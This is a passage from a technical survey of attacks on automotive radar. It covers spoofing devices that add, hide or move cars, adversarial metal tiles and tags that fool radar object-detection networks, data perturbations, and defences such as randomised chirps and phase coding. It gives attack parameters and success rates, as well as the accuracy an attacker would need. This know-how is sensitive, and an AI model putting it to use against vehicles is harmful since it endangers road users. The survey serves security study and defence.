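Vennam and colleagues avoid most of this work by reflecting the victim's own signal. Their device shifts the signal in frequency, amplifies it and sends it back. It measures the victim's starting frequency, slope and chirp interval from the incoming signal, but it doesn't have to predict when a chirp will start. The reflection stops when the radar pauses. The device also doesn't need to know how far away the victim is if the attacker only wants to add a fixed amount to the true distance.

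The victim radar was another Radarbook2, this time a 24 GHz version. Older car radars used that band. Vennam and colleagues call it a commercial radar, and anyone can buy one, but it is a development platform, not a sensor from a car. In the first tests, neither the radar nor the attacking device moved, which is equivalent to one car following another at the same speed. From 30 m away, the device made the measured distance follow a chosen curve while the measured speed stayed the same, then changed the speed alone, then changed both together. Static tests covered gaps from 30 to 100 m.

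In a further test, Vennam and colleagues mounted the radar on a moving car and placed the device on a tripod. The device added 30 m to the distance and 2 m/s to the speed, and a lidar beside it recorded the true values. From more than 400 readings, they report a median "success rate" of 98.2% for distance and 97.3% for speed. This rate is 100% minus the error, not the share of attacks that worked. The forged distance was therefore typically off by 1.8% (about 0.5 m in 30 m) and at worst by 7.2% (about 2.2 m). Speed was typically off by 2.7%, with a few readings off by about 10%.

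In the last test, a small robot carried the radar from 20 m to 35 m away from the device. The device made the radar report that the distance was shrinking or constant. To fake an absolute distance, the attacker has to know the true distance and speed at each moment, which Vennam and colleagues did because the robot followed a programmed route.

Their device also produces only one reflection, while a 4D imaging radar receives many from a real car. They accept that such a radar, combined with advanced software, could recognise the ghost as false.

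A simpler reflecting device is a backscatter tag, which changes its reflectivity many times a second. This shifts part of the reflected signal to a higher frequency and part to a lower one, and the radar detects the shifted parts as extra objects. Lazaro, Porcel and colleagues (2022), in *Automotive FMCW radar spoofing device based on a low-cost backscatter tag*, built a tag whose changes in reflection were comparable to the echo of a car at 24 GHz. They tested it on a radar evaluation board, which a chipmaker sells so that engineers can try out its components. When the tag moved towards the radar, the measurements showed two false targets, at a distance of 2.5 m in one test.

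The result shows that forging an echo doesn't require expensive equipment, but Lazaro and colleagues don't report the errors in distance or speed. Vennam and colleagues object that such tags also produce unwanted frequencies. The radar then reports several equally spaced ghosts, which software could easily recognise as an attack.

### Removing and moving a real car

Hunt and colleagues set out to remove real objects as well as add ghosts, without knowing the victim radar's settings in advance. Their system receives about six frames, estimates the chirp slope, chirp interval and frame interval, and predicts when the next frame will start. The attacker still has to know the position and speed of both the victim and the car to be removed.

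An attacker can hide a real car by exploiting the radar's detection threshold, which rises with the strength of the neighbouring cells. The attacker places a forged echo at the same distance and speed as the car but smears it over a few metres and a range of speeds. The smeared energy fills the neighbouring cells and raises the threshold above the car's own echo. The rest of the table barely changes, so a check on the radar's overall noise level, which might reveal ordinary jamming, would probably miss this attack.

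To make a car appear to move, the system hides the real one and adds a ghost elsewhere at the same time. This deals with the leftover echo from the real car, which Komissarov and Wool's experiment could not include.

Ordean and Garcia remove objects in a similar way, with noise just strong enough to raise the threshold. Their results depended on how the victim radar calculated that threshold. The noise hid every real object when the radar averaged the neighbouring cells, but when it ranked them by strength and used one value from the ranking, it still detected a corner reflector, a metal shape that returns a very strong echo. Hunt and colleagues attacked only radars that use the average, which they say are more common. They expect their method to work on other radars but had not tested this. Radars that pass the full table to a trained network, without a threshold, differ even more from those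 either team tested.

Hunt and colleagues tested their system at 77 GHz only in simulation. In 100 scenarios, an attacker 20 to 100 m from the victim tried to place a ghost 50 to 100 m away. The attack succeeded in over 90% of 500 frames. Of the successful ghosts, 90% were within 1.28 m of the intended distance for a long-range radar and within 1.09 m for a short-range radar. The average errors were larger, at 1.49 m and 4.29 m respectively, because in a few cases the system misjudged the victim's settings and the ghost landed very far from its target.

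In the simulated removals, the attacker was 75 m from the victim. The victim's chance of detecting a real car dropped steeply once the car was more than about 25 m away, the distance at which the car's echo was about as strong as the attacker's signal. Nearer cars returned echoes too strong to hide, as they do under jamming.

The physical tests used software-defined radios at 1.5 GHz for both attacker and victim. The sweep was only 25 MHz, so the victim could only separate objects at least about 6 m apart. Over 100 trials, with ghosts intended to appear 60 to 200 m away, the average error was 7.5 m in distance and 1.4 m/s in speed. The distance error is slightly larger than the 6 m resolution and matches Hunt and colleagues' simulation of this equipment. They attribute the less accurate speed to small random phase errors in the radios.

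In the first road tests, the attacker and the victim were parked 15 m apart while a car drove away at about 9 m/s. The victim stopped detecting the car as soon as the attacker began the removal attack. When the attacker added a ghost car, the victim reported a car approaching from 75 m at 10 m/s, while the real one was still driving away.

Then both vehicles moved, the attacker at 13 m/s and the victim at 4.5 m/s, so the gap between them grew. The victim's radar lost the attacker's vehicle and reported one approaching at 12 m/s. It detected the real vehicle again only when the attack ended. This is the most realistic of the driving tests, but Hunt and colleagues planned the drives, so they could know where the target would be. An attacker in traffic would have to measure the target's position continuously.

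The mmRAD jamming test in the previous section has the same gap and target speed as the parked tests, and Hunt and colleagues report a matching result against a radar with random timing. Both results evidently come from the same experiment, so the victim in the jamming test was also a 1.5 GHz radio, not a car radar.

### Choosing the angle

*Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Zhou and Yan, 2025) presented GhostRadar, an attack that creates false objects at chosen angles as well as distances. In a simulator that traces the paths of radio waves, the average error was 0.45 m in distance and 2.67 degrees in angle.

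The average angular error of 2.67 degrees matters more at long range than at short range. At 20 m it is a sideways error of 0.9 m, so a ghost aimed at the middle of a 3.5 m lane would stay in the lane. The sideways error reaches half the lane's width at about 38 m. At 50 m it is 2.3 m, which would put the ghost in the next lane. Individual ghosts would sometimes be further off than these averages.

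The attack on the Lincoln test car came before GhostRadar, and Hunt and colleagues credit it with forging direction. Komissarov and Wool describe its setup as complex, with synchronised transmitters on both sides of the road. Graff and Humphreys add that it relied on high-end test equipment and prior knowledge of the victim's signal. Their own system, like mmSpoof and MadRadar, does not need that knowledge, but none of the three forges direction. An attack that forged direction on real hardware without prior knowledge of the victim's signal would be a larger threat than any of these.

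### What the victims were

The table lists the equipment and results of each test.

| Work | Victim radar | Distance to attacker | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komissarov and Wool | Software radio at 1 GHz, joined by cable | 60 m, imitated by a delay | Nothing | Errors of about one resolution cell (5 m) |
| Ordean and Garcia | 77 GHz reference radar | 4 m | Nothing | Moving ghosts detected |
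| Graff and Humphreys | Simulation | 50 m | Simulated, 14 m/s | Signal tracked, no ghost sent |
| Vennam and colleagues | 24 GHz development radar | 30 to 100 m in static tests | Car or robot carrying the radar | Typical error 1.8% in distance, 2.7% in speed |
| Lazaro and colleagues | 24 GHz evaluation board | A few metres | Tag | Two ghosts detected |
| Hunt and colleagues, simulation | Simulated 77 GHz radars | 20 to 100 m | Simulated, up to 10 m/s | 90% of successful ghosts within 1.3 m |
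| Hunt and colleagues, road tests | Software radio at 1.5 GHz | 15 m when parked | Target car, then both vehicles | Real car removed or moved |
| Xiao and colleagues | Simulation | Simulated | Simulation only | Average error 0.45 m and 2.67 degrees |

None of these victim radars came from a production car. Only three were physical radars operating at 24 GHz or above, and the only one at 77 GHz was attacked from 4 m away.

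The software radios' antennas radiate widely, so the attacker hardly had to aim, whereas a 77 GHz transmitter with a narrow beam has to stay pointed at a moving car. But the radios' coarse timing made the attack harder. The system that Hunt and colleagues built could time a signal only to within about 40 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 6 m of range.

Finer range resolution hinders removing objects more than adding them. A radar with a 1 GHz sweep separates objects 15 cm apart, so a ghost car placed 1 m off target misses by about seven cells but is still plausible. To remove a real car, the forged echo has to cover the cells the car occupies, so the attacker must spread it over the whole uncertainty in position. The same power then covers more cells and raises the detection threshold less in each one. Hunt and colleagues' simulations at 77 GHz include this effect and still show removal working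 beyond 25 m. Their road tests don't include it, because each range cell was 6 m deep.

Cost also limits these attacks, though how much depends on the method. Hunt and colleagues estimate that equipment to run their system at 77 to 81 GHz would cost tens of thousands of dollars, mainly because it has to convert signals to and from those frequencies and record up to 4 GHz of spectrum at once. Ordean and Garcia's attacker needed only a radar like the victim's, because the attacker already knew the victim radar's settings. Graff and Humphreys designed their listening method for ordinary radar hardware so that an attacker would not need a wideband receiver.

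## Reflective objects and altered data that mislead the trained detector

An attacker can also mislead a radar without transmitting anything. An object fixed to a car or placed at the roadside changes the reflections that the radar receives, and someone with access to the data inside the car can change it before it reaches the detector. With either method, the attacker doesn't have to match the timing of the radar's chirps, which is what makes forging echoes so hard. Most of these attacks target the trained network that detects objects in the radar data.

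### How a small change causes an error

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input, computed to cause a chosen error. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

minimise S(X + δ) + α · C(δ)

X is the original input, such as a map of echo strength by distance and angle. S is the network's confidence in the correct answer, for example that a car is present. C is a penalty on the change, weighted by α. In an attack on data, C usually measures how much the values change, while for a physical object it can be the object's area.

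An attacker who knows the network's internal settings can find altered data that mislead it by using gradient descent, the method engineers use for training. The attacker keeps the settings fixed and adjusts the data to increase the network's error.

Small changes can have a large effect because many of them push in the same direction. Suppose a network takes in a map of 128 by 128 cells and its score is a sum in which the cells have weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If an attacker shifts every cell slightly in the direction that lowers the score, all 16,384 effects add up. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of cells, here 128. The attacker's change is therefore about 128 times as effective as the noise. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a network can cope with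 ordinary radar noise and still fail on a weaker change computed by an attacker.

### Metal tiles on the back of a car

*TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) used this principle to hide a real car. A car's echo is the sum of echoes from many small patches of its surface. Zhu and colleagues covered some patches with objects made of small metal tiles set at different angles. The metal blocks the radar wave, so each tile's echo replaces that of the bodywork behind it. A tile facing the radar returns a strong echo and a tilted one sends most of the wave elsewhere, so the angles set the strength of the echo from each covered patch.

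They calculated the angles in a simulation that added up the radar echoes from a three-dimensional model of the car and from lidar recordings of road scenes. Their optimization penalized the total area of the objects plus the average tilt of the tiles. They ran it over many simulated distances, headings, speeds and backgrounds so that one fixed design would work for a whole approach.

Zhu and colleagues attacked RODNet, a network that finds vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in a series of distance-and-angle maps. They trained it on CRUW, a public driving dataset, and mounted a radar evaluation board on the front of a test car. They drove towards the back of a sedan, from 20 m away to 2 m, ten times in each of four places. RODNet detected the bare sedan in 95% of 2,243 frames. When the sedan had two objects on its rear, RODNet detected it in 7% of 2,316 frames. Together, the objects covered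 0.06 m², or 2% to 3% of the rear of a typical sedan.

RODNet never detected the disguised car from more than 8 m away, and within 8 m it detected it in 20% of frames. A car that can stop from 80 km/h in 35 m could stop within 8 m from at most about 38 km/h, not counting any delay before it brakes. The attack would therefore be dangerous at ordinary city speeds if radar were the only sensor. Above about 60 km/h, the car has to start braking more than 20 m away, and the tests didn't cover those distances.

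The 93% success rate slightly overstates the effect, because it includes frames in which RODNet would have missed the car anyway. Frames from the same drive also resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to 40 independent trials than to 2,316. Neither point matters much, because the detection rate fell from 95% to 7%. In a similar test, a pedestrian carried objects with a total area of 0.04 m², and detection fell from 89% of frames to 5%.

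The attack needs so little area because RODNet's decision depends mostly on a few patches of the car, usually near those that return the strongest echoes. Ordinary metal boards covered about twice the area but had much less effect. Two boards at random angles hid the car in 7% of frames, hardly more than chance misses. Boards with computer-optimised size, position and angle hid it in 30%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an earlier spoofing method that adds one strong false echo, but it hid the car in only 15% of frames. They explain that the network recognises a car by the pattern of its echoes, which the false echo leaves in place. A trained detector may therefore resist some of the forged echoes that mislead a simpler radar. However, Zhu and colleagues added the false echo to the signals in software, and they didn't test the smeared echoes that Hunt and colleagues used to remove cars.

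The attacker needs to know the victim's network to calculate the best tiles, but can also use a similar one. Objects designed for RODNet hid the car from three other radar networks in 65%, 50% and 72% of frames. The results also depend on the car's shape. On the road, the same objects hid a different sedan in 88% of frames. In simulation, they hid two more sedans in 85% and 89% of frames, but an SUV in only 38%.

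These tests cover only hiding a car, not making it appear somewhere else. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) later applied a similar idea to several sensors. Two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from a test car's camera, lidar and radar at the same time, so adding more sensors doesn't necessarily defeat this kind of attack.

### Tags that change the measurement

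*MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) targets an earlier stage of radar processing, the Fourier transforms that turn echoes into distances, angles and speeds. It uses flat or three-dimensional tags made from engineered materials. Some tags absorb the radar wave, some reflect it strongly, and some pass only the part that oscillates in one direction. A simulator chooses each tag's size, position and pattern for a given scene. The attacker has to know the radar's frequency and bandwidth but not the details of its software.

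The attacks targeted a 24 GHz radar module, usually 4 m from the object. Across 17 types of object and 20 places, a single attempt succeeded 97% of the time for distance, 96% for angle and 91% for speed. An attempt on distance counted as a success if the error exceeded 0.9 m, or if the radar missed a real object or reported a false one. The thresholds were 10 degrees for angle and 0.19 m/s (less than 1 km/h) for speed. The errors were mostly larger, averaging 1.3 m for distance and 38 degrees for angle, with a median of 2.5 m/s for speed. When the team placed tags by judgement instead of using the simulator, fewer than 5% of attempts on distance and angle succeeded.

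Some tests resembled driving more closely, with the radar mounted on a car. A tag over a rock 3 m ahead hid the rock in 88% of attempts, and a tag at the roadside hid a pedestrian walking in front of the car in 89%. A tag hanging from a drone about 1.5 m ahead made the radar report a large obstacle in 95%. The drone case differs from a forged echo because there is a real object in front of the car, although its echo suggests a much larger one.

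The roadside attack would probably not work on a long-range car radar. The tag appeared about 40 degrees to one side, and these radars cover only 8 or 9 degrees to either side. A wide-angle corner radar would be more vulnerable.

Absorbing tags are also less effective than they may seem. The material in *MetaWave* weakens a reflection by 20 dB, to 1% of its power, which cuts the detection range to about a third under the fourth-power law. Even if the material covered a whole car, a radar that could normally detect the car at 250 m would still detect it at about 79 m. That is too late for a car that needs 93 m to stop from 130 km/h, but early enough at city speeds. The material works between 18 and 40 GHz, so an attacker would need a different one for a 77 GHz radar.

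Chen and colleagues argue that the method should carry over to 77 GHz because the same physics applies, but they did not test that band or any finished commercial product. They tested a moving radar only at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, and the attacks still succeeded in 92% to 93% of attempts. *mmVanish* extends the hiding attack to several radars at once.

A comparison with *TileMask* suggests that removing an echo generally takes more material than changing the few features on which a trained network relies. Chen and colleagues' tags had to cover at least 20% to 40% of the area that an object presents to the radar, which would be 0.5 to 1 m² on the back of a sedan. Zhu and colleagues needed 0.06 m². The ratio is rough because the radars and distances differ.

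### Panels that imitate another scene

A metasurface is a flat panel of many small reflectors that an electronic circuit can switch. In a common design, each reflector returns the wave either unchanged or shifted by half a cycle. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) used such a panel to imitate events that were not happening. They recorded the signal from a real event, such as a person moving, and trained a neural network to predict how each setting of the panel changes the received signal. They then searched for a sequence of settings that reproduced the recording.

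Kortz and colleagues call the result a physical deepfake and distinguish it from an adversarial perturbation, which leaves the measurement close to the real scene and exploits a weakness in the network. A deepfake makes the measurement match a different scene, so even a perfect network would give the wrong answer and retraining offers no protection.

The experiments tested indoor sensing with Wi-Fi devices and laboratory equipment, not vehicles or car radar. In one test the attacker had no access to the victim's receiver and had to estimate the panel's effect with a separate antenna. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings still assigned 58% of the fakes to the activity the attacker intended, compared with 20% expected by chance.

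Conditions on a road are very different from those in a room. The attacker fits the panel's settings to one fixed arrangement of transmitter, receiver and surroundings, and the analysis assumes that nothing else moves, but a moving car changes the arrangement continuously. If a 77 GHz radar moves 1 mm closer to a reflector, the phase of the echo turns by about half a circle. At a wavelength of 5 cm, which is typical of Wi-Fi, the same movement turns it by about 14 degrees. Kortz and colleagues also found that the attack gets harder as the number of signal values the panel must control together increases, and a car radar with 192 antenna pairs and hundreds of samples in each chirp records a great many values.

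### Changing the numbers directly

A digital attack alters the radar data directly, without changing the physical scene. *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers* (2025) alters point clouds, the lists of reflections that a radar produces, to mislead R-PointNet, a network that classifies objects from their radar points. The attack, R-C&W, adapts to radar a well-known method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that alters a network's output. On point clouds from recorded radar measurements, changes that the paper calls indistinguishable "could dramatically degrade" the classification.

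The result concerns a classifier, which labels objects that the radar has already found. An error could make it label a pedestrian as a car, but wouldn't necessarily remove the object from the radar's output. "Indistinguishable" also means less for radar than for photographs, because a person might look at a photograph, but nobody inspects a car's point cloud on the road. A more useful limit is whether the change stays within the radar's normal errors.

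A point cloud also gives the attacker fewer numbers to change than a full map does. Twenty reflections with five values each make 100 numbers, compared with 16,384 in the earlier example. By the same simplified calculation, a computed change would be only about 10 times as effective as noise, rather than 128 times. The 2025 result suggests that such a change can still mislead the detector.

Changing the radar data has less effect when a network also uses a camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered radar point clouds from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in three ways and fed them to five systems that combine radar with a camera. Two of the systems detect objects and three estimate distances across the image. The changes did limited harm, and less to object detection than to distance estimation. Zhou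 and colleagues attribute this to the systems filtering the sparse radar points and relying mostly on detailed camera features.

That is only partly reassuring, because a system that barely reacts to false radar data probably also gains little from true radar data, which is most useful when fog or darkness has spoiled the camera image. The attacker in this study also knew nothing of the networks' settings, so the changes were not computed against a particular network, unlike δ in the formula above. Changes computed that way might do more damage.

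*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) points to another limit on what an attacker gains from trained software. It examines the kind of scanner that airports use to screen passengers, rather than a driving system, and the attacker does transmit. The scanner moves an antenna across a 25 cm square, takes 31,250 measurements of a target 23 cm away, and combines them into an image. The attacker sends a signal during each measurement, with its strength and phase set to bring the final image close to a chosen false one.

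Dorje and colleagues recorded clean and attacking signals with two 76 to 81 GHz boards and combined them in software, because low-cost radar hardware cannot synchronise a scanner and an attacker closely enough to run the whole attack live. Across ten methods of computing the image, an attacker with moderate power could hide or alter the target. The team was surprised that the trained methods were more robust than the classical ones. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' radar network resisted a forged echo that misleads simpler processing.

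The scanner result gives little indication of how hard it is to attack a car. An attacker would have to stay synchronised with a moving radar, whereas the scanner measures from positions known in advance and can take hours to produce one image.

### From edited data to objects on a road

A change to the data that misleads a detector may be impossible to produce on a road. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) makes this point about lidar, and *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (2020) criticises most attacks on point clouds for moving many points without considering how hard that would be in practice. Producing such changes in radar data involves further difficulties.

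Software can move one point 10 cm sideways without changing the points around it, but a reflector generally cannot. Even an imaging radar cannot separate reflections a few centimetres apart at the same distance and speed, so the echo from a small object blends with the echo from the bodywork beside it. The radar may then report one point somewhere between them, or none if the combined echo falls below the detection threshold. A passive object also cannot produce an echo that appears closer than the object itself, and neither can a device that only delays the signal.

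The interference between echoes changes as the radar approaches the car ahead. If one reflecting point on that car lies directly in front of the radar and another lies 0.7 m to its side, the second is 12 mm further from the radar at a distance of 20 m and 31 mm further at 8 m. The difference between their round trips grows by 37 mm, more than nine wavelengths, so the two echoes reinforce and cancel each other about nine times. An attacker who relies on one exact pattern of interference would succeed only at certain distances. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by optimising over many simulated positions and by changing the strength of the echoes.

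Misleading the detector is harder with an object beside the road than with one on the target. The rear of a car in the same lane stays almost square to the radar. As the radar approaches from 20 m to 4 m, a tag 2 m to the side of the car's path moves from 6 to 27 degrees off centre, so it turns through 21 degrees relative to the radar. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks on distance and angle succeeded in more than 90% of attempts when the tag was turned by up to 12 degrees from its planned orientation.

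Radar data also vary from frame to frame, because weak reflections pass the threshold in one frame and miss it in the next. An attacker who computes a new change for each frame has to read the data, calculate the change and write the result before the detector runs, and the front radars in the interference simulations described earlier produce a frame about every 26 milliseconds. A fixed object needs no calculation during the attack, but it has to work in nearly every frame. In *TileMask*, the detector found the sedan only about four times in the 58 frames of an average approach. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a car's software might dismiss such isolated detections as false alarms, but they didn't test a tracker.

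The objects hid the sedan in 92% of frames across 200 simulated scenes and in 93% of frames on the road. The results probably agree this closely because the simulation allowed only changes that a real object could make, whereas attacks on recorded data often allow any change that is small enough. The agreement holds for approaches from directly behind, within 20 m, with one type of radar.

Evidence from roads is scarce for other sensors too. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles' perception systems and listed limited real-world testing and short evaluations among the main research gaps.

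### What the attacker has to reach

The attacks need very different kinds of access.

| Work | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The victim's network or a similar one, and the shape of the target car or a similar one | The target car |
| Chen and colleagues | The radar's frequency and bandwidth, and the layout of the scene | The object or a place near it |
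| Kortz and colleagues | The position of the devices and how the panel affects their signal | The room |
| *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers* | The network's settings | The data inside the car |
| Zhou and colleagues | Nothing about the network's settings | The radar's point cloud |
| Dorje and colleagues | The scanner's signal, timing and positions | A place near the scanner |

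Attacks on data require the most access. Someone who can rewrite a car's point cloud while it is driving has already broken into its electronics, and could perhaps change the detector's output or the braking commands instead. These results are therefore better evidence that a network is fragile than that such an attack is likely on the road. They still matter for physical attacks, because a network that fails on small changes to its data may also fail on changes caused by a reflector.

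Zhu and colleagues point out that an attacker could learn about the network from the driving software that some companies publish, or by buying the same model of car and studying it. A carmaker can change the network with a software update, but the group's results on transfer between networks suggest that the same tiles might still work about half the time or more.

Attackers might also interfere before a car leaves the factory. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, for example by swapping labels, so that the trained network makes errors. The attacker needs access to the developer's data but not to the car or the road.

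### Few tests on 4D radar

Few attacks, if any, seem to target detectors built for 4D imaging radar, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest are the attack on the point-cloud classifier and the study by Zhou and colleagues, which uses a dataset from older radars that don't measure height. RODNet's maps also contain distance and angle but no height.

4D radar could make tile attacks harder. The evaluation board that Zhu and colleagues used has a short antenna array, equivalent to about eight elements in a horizontal row. The rule of thumb given earlier puts its resolution at about 14 degrees, which is 2 m at a distance of 8 m. Beyond 8 m, the rear of the sedan therefore fitted within one resolution width. The tiles worked in every frame at those distances, though the match may be a coincidence. An imaging radar with a resolution of 1 degree would divide the same car into about 13 parts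 at 8 m and 5 parts at 20 m, and the tiles would have to produce a misleading pattern across all of them.

Measuring height would help less, because at a vertical resolution of 5 degrees, the whole rear of a 1.4 m high car more than 16 m away fits within one resolution width.

More detailed input could also help an attacker who changes the data, because it contains more numbers to alter. By this reasoning, networks that take in the radar's full table of signal strengths would be the most exposed, although a physical object could affect only the cells that its own echo reaches.

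An attack computed for one imaging radar may not work on another, because it may exploit peculiarities that the network learned from a single radar model's data. Zhu and colleagues' transfer tests changed the network but kept the same radar board, so they don't show how much less effective an attack would be if the attacker guessed the wrong radar.

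## Defences built into the radar

A radar can defend itself by varying its signal unpredictably or by checking whether what it receives could have come from a real object. How well either defence works depends on the attacker's method. A device that generates its own chirps must predict what the radar will send next, but one that reflects the radar's signal, as mmSpoof does, preserves many kinds of random variation in what it sends back.

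Varying the signal does nothing against Zhu and colleagues' metal tiles, because a tile returns a genuine echo of whatever chirp the radar sends.

### A wrong guess about the slope

Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, used a 60 GHz Texas Instruments radar on their test car. Each chirp rises by 10 MHz per microsecond for 30 microseconds, a sweep of 300 MHz, so the radar can separate objects 50 cm apart.

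Suppose an attacker copies this chirp but gets the slope wrong by 1%. The gap between the two frequencies, which should stay constant, grows by 0.1 MHz every microsecond and has drifted by 3 MHz when the chirp ends. On this radar 3 MHz corresponds to 45 m. The Fourier transform therefore finds a little of the forged echo in each of 90 distance cells instead of all of it in one. For a slope error ΔS and a chirp of duration T, the number of cells is:

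N = ΔS · T²

| Error in slope | Drift during the chirp | Spread in distance | Power lost in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03 MHz | 0.45 m | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 0.3 MHz | 4.5 m | 9.5 dB |
| 1% | 3 MHz | 45 m | 19.5 dB |
| 10% | 30 MHz | 450 m | 29.5 dB |

To create a clean ghost target, an attacker must match the radar's chirp slope to within about 0.01%. Attackers can get close to that accuracy by listening to several frames, but only if the slope stays the same from frame to frame.

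If the slope is fixed, an attacker's slightly wrong copy of the chirp also produces the same smear in every chirp, so the smear adds up coherently over the frame. This creates no ghost, but it raises the detection threshold along 45 m of road and could hide a real car, much as Hunt and colleagues' removal attack does.

If the radar instead picks a new slope at random for every chirp, the smears differ and do not add in phase, so the attacker loses another 21 dB over 128 chirps. The signal from an outside transmitter 50 m away, as strong as the victim's radar, starts 35 dB above the echo of a car at that distance. With a typical slope error of 1%, it would end up about 6 dB below the echo.

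An attacker who measures each chirp as it arrives does not have enough time to find its slope precisely. As a rough rule, listening for a time t reveals the slope to within 1/t². Listening for one microsecond gives an error of 1 MHz per microsecond, which is 10% of a slope of 10 MHz per microsecond. Reducing the error to 0.01% takes about 30 microseconds, the full length of the chirp. A very strong signal allows a better estimate, but probably not the thousandfold improvement needed to reach 0.01% in one microsecond.

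Varying the slope from chirp to chirp also affects the radar's measurements of real objects, because their beat frequency depends on the slope. A 1% change shifts the measured position of a car at 50 m by one distance cell, and a 10% change shifts it by ten. The radar therefore has to rescale every chirp before it can compare phases and work out speed, which Vennam and colleagues expect to make the processing significantly more complex. A hybrid design that mixes a few known slopes in a fixed order would be simpler, but an attacker could learn the order.

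### Shuffled chirps

The radar in *BlueFMCW* (Moon, Park and Kim, 2020) keeps the slope of its chirps constant, but cuts each chirp into 32 pieces and sends them in random order. The idea comes from Bluetooth, which hops between radio channels to avoid interference.

A real echo is a delayed copy of the shuffled signal, so its beat frequency is the same in every piece. A forged chirp that rises in the usual way differs in frequency from each piece by a different amount, so its energy spreads over many beat frequencies. The radar then puts the received pieces back in order of frequency. This restores the full sweep, which gives a distance resolution 32 times finer than a single piece would.

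Moon and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, with one stationary object 25 m away and one to ten hostile or interfering radars. With ordinary chirps, the object's peak was typically about 2 dB stronger than the strongest false peak, and with shuffled chirps it was about 19 dB stronger. Putting the shuffled pieces back in order contributed more than 7 dB. The slope also mattered, because some slopes concentrate the false signals at a few frequencies. Making the slope 7% steeper reduced the margin by 7 dB.

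Shuffling spreads the attacker's energy over many distances rather than removing it, so the noise rises by about as much as it does in an ordinary radar under the same attack. Moon and colleagues consider this less serious than a ghost object. That seems right for one attacker, but more noise also makes the radar miss objects with weak reflections, such as pedestrians.

Several assumptions make the 19 dB hard to carry over to a road:

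- The false signals were 2.5 to 6 dB weaker than the object's echo. That suits an attacker imitating a real car, but another radar at full power is far stronger than an echo.
- The chirp swept about 5.1 GHz, slightly more than the whole band from 76 to 81 GHz. A narrower sweep makes the pieces narrower too, so a forged chirp strays less far in frequency.
- The simulation let in false signals that a real receiver's filter would mostly block, so in this respect it understates the protection.
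- The object didn't move. The simulated chirp lasts 205 microseconds, during which the phase of an echo from a car closing at 30 m/s turns by almost a full circle. Reordering the pieces would break up that smooth turn, and the radar would have to correct for the car's speed to recover a sharp peak.

### Marking the radar's own signal

Sun and colleagues propose a challenge-response scheme. The radar starts each chirp at a random phase and checks whether the returning signal carries the same phases. It subtracts each chirp's random phase from the signal it receives, after which real echoes add in step and a forged signal without the right phases does not.

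Sun and colleagues tried this against an attacker who sent every chirp with the same phase, and the forged object appeared as a smear instead of a peak. When they randomised the starting frequency instead, the attack had no meaningful effect. On their radar, an error of 1 MHz in the starting frequency moves a ghost by 15 m, so a ghost would jump to a different distance with each chirp. They give no success rates for either test, and the attacker did not try to adapt.

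The random phase changes from chirp to chirp but not within one, so it spreads the forged energy over speed but leaves it at the distance the attacker chose. With 128 chirps, each speed cell receives 21 dB less than if all the energy were in one cell. A forged signal that starts 35 dB above a car's echo would still be 14 dB above it at every speed, and could hide a real car at that distance. The pattern would be easy to recognise, since an ordinary object does not appear at every speed at once.

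The phases also have to be new in every frame. In Graff and Humphreys' simulation, the attacker decoded a pattern that repeated from frame to frame.

A radar can also put the code inside each chirp. Moon and colleagues object that the abrupt phase changes require costly equipment. They also doubt an earlier scheme that varies the chirp's strength according to a secret function, because it depends on precise control of that strength and might not work in noise.

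### Attackers that return the signal

Vennam and colleagues argue that their reflecting device still works against these defences, because the returned signal keeps any hopping or coding that the radar applied. They didn't test the device against a radar that used these defences.

A device that only delays the radar's signal returns exactly what a more distant object would, whatever the waveform. It can only place ghost objects beyond itself, so it cannot fake a car braking between itself and the radar.

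mmSpoof shifts the frequency instead, which lets it place ghosts nearer, and this leaves two weaknesses. One is the slope. On Sun and colleagues' radar, a shift of 2 MHz moves the ghost by 30 m. If the slope varies by 10% either way from chirp to chirp, the same shift moves it by anything from 27 to 33 m. Once the radar has rescaled the chirps, real objects stay in one cell and the ghost is spread over about twelve.

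A faster device could overcome this defence. To keep the error in a 30 m displacement under half a metre, the attacker needs to know the chirp's slope only to within about 1.7%, which takes 2 to 3 microseconds of listening by the rough rule above. The device would then have to change its frequency shift while the chirp was still arriving. Vennam and colleagues estimated the slope on a laptop, with a typical error below 0.05%. They acknowledge that a radar that changes its settings faster than the attacker can estimate them would defeat the attack.

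mmSpoof's other weakness is that it needs evenly spaced chirps, because it controls the ghost's speed by choosing a frequency shift that completes a whole number of cycles between chirps. A 2 MHz shift completes a cycle every half a microsecond, so if the radar delays each chirp by a random amount of up to half a microsecond, the ghost's phase becomes random and its energy spreads over all speeds. The delay barely affects real objects, since the phase of an echo from a car closing at 10 m/s turns by less than 1 degree in that time. This suggests that random timing would disturb the echoes of real objects much less than random slopes do, although it would leave the same stripe across speeds as random phases. Vennam and colleagues list random chirp timing as a possible countermeasure but don't test it.

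Shuffling the chirps restricts the reflector only slightly. Its shift has to complete a whole number of cycles within each piece, or the reordering breaks up the ghost. With Moon and colleagues' settings, the reflector can still place a ghost at positions 0.95 m apart.

### Listening while silent

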